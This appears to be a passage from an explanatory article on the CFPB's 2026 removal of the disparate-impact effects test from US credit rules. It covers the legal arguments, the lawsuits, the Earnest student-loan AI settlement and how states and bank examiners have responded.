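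Suppose two such applicants, one from A and one from B, each have a true 6% chance of default. A model that estimates 6% for the first and 9% for the second fails this test. If their true chances were 6% and 9%, the same estimates would pass, although the lender could still be liable for direct discrimination if it used a protected characteristic to get the second figure. But nobody observes an individual's true chance of default, and a lender that has refused most applicants from a group has too few repayment records to tell whether the 9% reflects the applicant's true risk or an error in the model.

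## The 2026 removal of the effects test from US credit rules

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) deleted the effects test from US credit rules in a rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July. For almost fifty years, the test had let people challenge a neutral scoring rule without proving that anyone meant to harm them, much as Europe's law on indirect discrimination does. For credit cards, personal loans and student loans, a lender now breaks the federal credit rules only if it treats people differently because of a protected characteristic.

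### From an employment case to the credit rules

The effects test comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black than White workers, and the company could not show that they were related to job performance. The Supreme Court held that the requirements violated the Civil Rights Act of 1964, regardless of the company's intent.

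Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act three years later, which at first banned only discrimination based on sex and marital status. In 1976 it re-enacted the whole Act and extended the ban to race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. The Senate committee responsible for the bill wrote that courts and agencies could "look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and cited *Griggs* as a guide.

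The Federal Reserve wrote the original Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In 1977 it added a statement that Congress had intended an effects test, and in 1985 it set out the steps of the test in official commentary. Under another comment, lenders could face disparate-impact claims over neutral factors in credit scoring systems. Eight federal agencies endorsed the test in 1994, and the CFPB kept it when it took over the regulation in 2011.

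The reversal began in April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The CFPB proposed removing the effects test that November and gave the public 32 days to comment. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the proposal without changes (CFPB, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, 2026).

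### What Regulation B now prohibits

The amended regulation states that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". The official commentary still bans lenders from using neutral criteria as proxies "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" a protected group. The CFPB also deleted the warning about scoring systems but kept a comment that such systems generally "treat all applicants objectively".

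| What the lender does | Before the change | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Uses race as an input | Disparate treatment | Disparate treatment |
| Adds postcodes to the model in order to refuse Black applicants | Disparate treatment | Disparate treatment, through an intentional proxy |
| Lets the model choose variables that predict default, and approves one group far less often | Possible disparate impact | No violation |
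| Favours graduates of mostly Black colleges in order to narrow a gap | Disputed | Possibly an intentional proxy |

The third row describes nearly every scoring model in use. The lender in the opening example has an approval ratio of 0.70. Under the old test, it could have been liable for keeping its model if a claimant had found another that was almost as accurate and had an approval ratio of 0.77. The claimant now has to show that somebody chose the model, or one of its variables, because of its expected effect on group B. A training procedure that only minimises prediction error produces no such evidence.

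A lender probably isn't liable just because it knows about the gap. In 1979 the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts preference for veterans in public jobs, which mostly helped men. The Court held that intent means choosing a policy "because of" its effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it. That was a constitutional case, and courts could read the CFPB's wording differently. But a lender that measures its gap, considers a fairer model and rejects it for being slightly less accurate seems unlikely to be liable.

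A lender that corrects its gap has less legal certainty, because the new comment also covers intentionally "advantaging" people. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance, comments from the Consumer Bankers Association and the US Chamber of Commerce suggest that lenders may stop looking for disparities because they fear the CFPB would treat any correction as disparate treatment. Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may still estimate applicants' race to check their own decisions. The CFPB declined, because the guidance needed would be too detailed for a regulation and because it has no authority over the other laws that make lenders run these checks. The regulation still lets lenders collect otherwise forbidden information for a self-test.

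The same rule also limits special purpose credit programmes, which can narrow gaps by offering loans to a group that would otherwise struggle to get them, such as minority-owned businesses. Companies that lend for profit may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. If they use another protected characteristic, such as age, they need evidence that each borrower would otherwise have been refused because of it.

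### The wording of the 1974 Act

The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate-impact claims. It has decided the question for several similar laws, mainly by checking whether their wording refers to the consequences of an action or only to the motives of the person acting.

| Law | Key wording | Does it allow disparate-impact claims? |
|---|---|---|
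| Civil Rights Act, employment | "otherwise adversely affect" | Yes (1971) |
| Age discrimination in employment, first clause | discriminate "because of" age | No (2005) |
| Age discrimination in employment, second clause | "otherwise adversely affect" | Yes (2005) |
| Fair Housing Act, section 804 (sales and rentals) | "otherwise make unavailable" | Yes (2015) |
| Fair Housing Act, section 805 (home loans) | discriminate "because of" race | Yes (2015) |
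| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | discriminate "on the basis of" race | Undecided |

The CFPB argues that the credit law works like the first clause of the age law. Both are plain bans on discrimination, with no phrase such as "otherwise adversely affect". In 2005 the justices disagreed about whether the second clause allows disparate-impact claims, but those on both sides agreed that the first clause rules them out.

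Opponents of the removal point to the Act's phrase "on the basis of". The National Fair Housing Alliance notes that the Supreme Court used the same phrase in *Griggs* to describe barriers that discriminate in effect. The Act also uses "on the basis of" for race and sex but "because" for income from public assistance, which one group took as a sign that Congress meant the first phrase to be broader. The difference is weak evidence because the law in *Griggs* itself used "because of", so the choice of phrase doesn't seem to matter. The CFPB attributes the difference to grammar.

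Section 805 of the Fair Housing Act helps the opponents much more. It bans discrimination in home lending in wording close to that of the credit law, and although it doesn't mention effects, the Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB answers that other parts of section 805 show that Congress meant it to. One clause protects property appraisers who consider factors other than race and the other protected traits, which would be pointless unless a neutral factor could otherwise make an appraiser liable. By contrast, the exemptions in the credit law, such as the one that allows scoring systems to use age, only excuse what would otherwise be disparate treatment.

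The difference is real, but it is unclear how much it mattered to the Court, because the Court said little about why section 805 covers disparate impact. The CFPB acknowledges this and supplies the missing explanation from its own reading of an older case about school funding.

The CFPB gives the 1976 Senate report little weight because Congress votes on laws, not committee reports. Some of its supporters add that the report came two years after the original ban, but this point is not very strong, since Congress had the report when it re-enacted the Act in 1976 and kept the same operative words. Bills to limit the Act to intentional discrimination failed in 1995 and 1997. Opponents of the removal also cite the Act's rule that punitive damages depend partly on how far a violation was "intentional", which suggests to them that some violations are not. The CFPB replies that the rule may only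 distinguish between degrees of intent, such as deliberate and reckless conduct.

Lower courts have mostly supported the opponents' view that the credit law allows disparate-impact claims, but with little analysis. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts accepted such claims, one in a decision later vacated on other grounds, and two others assumed without deciding that the claims were possible. By contrast, all nine appeals courts that had considered disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act had accepted them by the time Congress amended that law, and the Supreme Court took this as support for the claims.

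A court that focuses on the wording of the ban will probably side with the CFPB. The opponents' chances depend on how much weight a court gives section 805 and the 1976 re-enactment. Neither the 1977 reading nor the 2026 one gets automatic deference, because the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright* (2024) that courts decide what a statute means.

### Racial balancing, innovation and proof of intent

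The CFPB also argues that the effects test pushes lenders to consider race, which the Act forbids. To avoid a claim, a lender has to estimate its applicants' race, compare approval rates and change its policies in response. The CFPB fears that some lenders would go further and balance outcomes by race, which could raise the constitutional problems that members of the Supreme Court described in the New Haven firefighters' exam case. The CFPB did not decide the constitutional question, but argued that its reading of the Act avoids it.

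The National Fair Housing Alliance objects that the CFPB gave no example of racial balancing from five decades of the effects test. It argues that typical corrections to lending policies remove an obstacle for everybody, and cites changes in how lenders treat untaxed income. Suppose a lender requires an income of $4,000 a month before tax. A worker who earns $4,000 and pays 20% in tax takes home $3,200 and qualifies. Someone with $3,500 in untaxed disability benefits has more to spend but is refused. If the lender converts the benefits to their pre-tax equivalent, $4,375, this applicant also qualifies, and nobody else loses a loan.

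Replacing a scoring model, by contrast, can cause some applicants to lose approval. In the earlier example of a search for a fairer model, dropping two variables raised approvals in group B by 36 and lowered them in group A by 36. The lender could avoid most of those refusals by approving more people overall, but it would take on more risk. The CFPB's worry about race-conscious decisions is therefore more plausible for scoring models than for simple rules about income.

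The CFPB argues that uncertainty about how a new policy will affect protected groups can deter lenders from adopting it, even if it would expand credit. Suppose a lender's old scorecard approves 60% of group A and 48% of group B, and a new model would approve 75% and 56%. More people in both groups would get loans, but the ratio of group B's approval rate to group A's would fall from 0.80 to 0.75. A cautious lender might keep the old scorecard. The effects test didn't require this, since it allowed justified disparities, but to switch, the lender would have had to search for a fairer model and accept some legal risk.

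The CFPB cited no example of a lender that held back for this reason. Some of the companies the CFPB hoped to free from the test had defended it. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance, the Innovation Council, whose members include Upstart, Block and Plaid, called disparate-impact liability a "pro-innovation framework for preventing discrimination".

The case for the effects test is clearest where nobody chose the harmful pattern. In the earlier example about work experience, a model without sex as an input rejected reliable women while accepting riskier men, though the lender's staff had only fitted it to past loans. They had no intent to discriminate, so a search of the lender's emails would find no evidence of it. Coots and colleagues found a similar pattern on a real lending platform, where women were overcharged. Regulation B no longer lets borrowers challenge that overcharging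 as disparate impact.

The CFPB answers that the Act still covers proxies and pretexts, and that liability for disparate impact could burden AI developers and slow the use of models that expand credit. It doesn't deny that some neutral practices with unequal effects will now be legal, but calls this "a choice of Congress", so the disagreement is about what Congress meant.

### Two lawsuits

On 27 May 2026 the National Fair Housing Alliance sued the CFPB in federal court in Washington, together with Rise Economy, a California non-profit, and BLDS and SolasAI, two companies that test lenders' models for bias. The two non-profits were the first consumer advocacy groups to sue over the rule, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B* (2026). BLDS statistician Bernard Siskin worked on the Upstart monitorship,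 and SolasAI sells software that detects and reduces bias in credit models.

The plaintiffs claim that the rule contradicts the Act and that the CFPB failed to justify it. They also object to the procedure, including the short comment period, which fell over Thanksgiving, and argue that Russell Vought, the acting director who signed the rule, holds the post unlawfully. The CFPB argues that the number and detail of the comments show that people had enough time.

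BLDS and SolasAI say they have already lost work because lenders are cutting back on fair-lending tests. There is little other evidence of the rule's early effects, and both companies need to show harm to sue. An anonymous commenter on the proposal had expected compliance programmes to stay much the same, since other laws would still expose banks to disparate-impact claims.

The plaintiffs did not ask the judge, Beryl Howell, to suspend the rule while the case is under way, so it took effect on schedule. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that both sides agreed to ask for judgment on the written record, with the last brief due on 12 January 2027.

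On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second suit, in federal court in Massachusetts, challenging the same parts of the rule. The National Consumer Law Center, which announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), represents the plaintiffs together with the Legal Defense Fund, one of the two advocacy groups in the Upstart agreement. Neither court appears to have ruled by early December 2026.

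The lasting effect of a ruling will depend on its reasoning. If a judge strikes down the rule because the CFPB explained it badly, the CFPB could try again, and the meaning of the Act would stay unsettled. If the Supreme Court holds that the Act covers only intentional discrimination, no later CFPB could restore the effects test unless Congress amended the law. Consumer Finance Monitor predicts that the Washington case will reach the Supreme Court, says the conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB, and suggests that the Trump administration may want that outcome.

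Lenders can rely on the rule in the meantime because the Act protects a creditor that follows an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later overturns it. A lender that stopped looking for fairer models in July 2026 would therefore have a defence against claims about its decisions since then.

### Mortgages and refusal notices

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over home loans. Claimants can therefore still bring these claims over the underwriting software and strict lender standards that account for much of the gap in US mortgage refusals, but federal law no longer allows them over a similar model for credit cards or personal loans.

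Even for mortgages, the Fair Housing Act only partly replaces what the CFPB removed, because it covers race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status and national origin, but not age, marital status or income from public assistance. If a mortgage lender refuses anyone whose income comes mostly from sources other than wages, a 70-year-old applicant can no longer use Regulation B to challenge that policy for its effect on older people. The CFPB's rule also leaves out many car dealers that lend to customers, because the Federal Reserve kept the power to write their credit rules.

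Lenders must still tell refused applicants the specific reasons. The CFPB's guide to the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, still lists notices of refusal among its subjects. The CFPB explained in a 2022 circular that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from this duty. It warned lenders in a 2023 circular not to pick the nearest reason from its sample form if that reason doesn't match the real one. For example, if a model marked someone down for the college they attended, the lender can't tick "income insufficient". The duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on whether the circulars remain in force.

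An accurate notice can reveal a suspicious variable, but federal credit law no longer requires lenders to justify neutral variables with unequal effects, so an applicant who learns of one can do less about it under that law.

### Earnest and the default rate of a college

State law can fill some of the gap. On 10 July 2025, a year before the federal change took effect, the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. The state's attorney general, Andrea Campbell, had alleged that its underwriting disadvantaged Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. Earnest had used AI models since 2014 to decide on personal and student loans. Early in its three-stage process, it applied "knockout rules" that automatically rejected some applicants, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025).

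One disputed input was the "Cohort Default Rate", which *Disparate Impact Lives* (Gray, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes as the average rate of loan defaults associated with a particular college. The rate reflects the records of the applicant's former classmates, not the applicant's own. The attorney general alleged that its use led to worse results for Black and Hispanic applicants.

Such a variable can create a disparity between people who repay equally well. Suppose two colleges each have 1,000 former students with loans. At both, 2% of graduates and 22% of students who left without a degree default.

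| | College X | College Y |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 950 | 600 |
| Left without a degree | 50 | 400 |
| Defaults | 19 + 11 = 30 | 12 + 88 = 100 |
| College's default rate | 3% | 10% |

A lender that refinances graduates' loans and uses the college's default rate as its estimate of their risk would treat Y's graduates as more than three times as risky as X's, although both groups default 2% of the time. If Black students are more likely to attend colleges like Y, the model would show a racial gap in risk that does not exist among these applicants. In this example, a model fitted to the lender's own loans to graduates would give the college's rate no weight. In real data the rate may help to predict default, because it also reflects graduates' earnings. The lender can test how much accuracy the rate adds and how it affects each group.

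The attorney general alleged that Earnest had not run such tests. According to National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI-Based Fair Lending Violations*, the attorney general also alleged that Earnest poorly oversaw its models and the staff who overrode them, and that its refusal notices gave inaccurate reasons.

One of the knockout rules was based on immigration status. Regulation B lets lenders consider immigration status when they assess whether they could collect a debt. For example, a visa that runs out in six months is relevant to a ten-year loan. But the knockout rule rejects applicants before the lender has looked at their income, credit record or visa length. It also falls mostly on people born abroad, so it can produce gaps in approval rates by ethnicity and national origin.

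Under the settlement, Earnest must stop using the college default rate and the immigration rule. It must also set up a detailed corporate governance system and keep written policies for the responsible and lawful use of AI (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*). Earnest admitted no wrongdoing (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Massachusetts AG Reaches Settlement With Student Loan Company Earnest Operations LLC*, 2025). Because the case settled, no court decided whether using the variables was illegal or how large the disparities were.

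The attorney general relied on both the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the state's ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. A similar case today would have to rely much more on the state law. Metrey (2025), in *No AI Law?*, sees the settlement as proof that a state can act against a lender's model without a special AI law, and as a guide to the controls that regulators will expect. But a ban on unfair practices is a broad standard. It doesn't include the step-by-step test that Regulation B once gave lenders, or specify how good a fairer model has to be before a lender must switch to it.

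### Diverging states and bank examiners

In December 2025 New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted rules that spell out how disparate-impact claims work under the state's Law Against Discrimination, which covers credit as well as housing and employment. A personal loan model with unequal effects can therefore lead to a claim in New Jersey even though federal credit rules no longer recognise such claims.

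Colorado, by contrast, has dropped a planned requirement that companies using AI for important decisions, including lending, take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The requirement was part of the state's 2024 AI Act, which lawmakers have since replaced with a law that omits it and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lenders that operate nationwide may still test one model against the strictest state's standard, because maintaining a separate model for each state is expensive. Residents of other states would then benefit too, but could not require lenders to do this.

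In July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop examining for disparate impact. The maps of AI use that examiners now request from banks don't show how each model affects different groups. The instruction also covers mortgages, so examiners no longer check national banks' mortgage models for disparate impact, although the banks can still face disparate-impact claims over those models in court.
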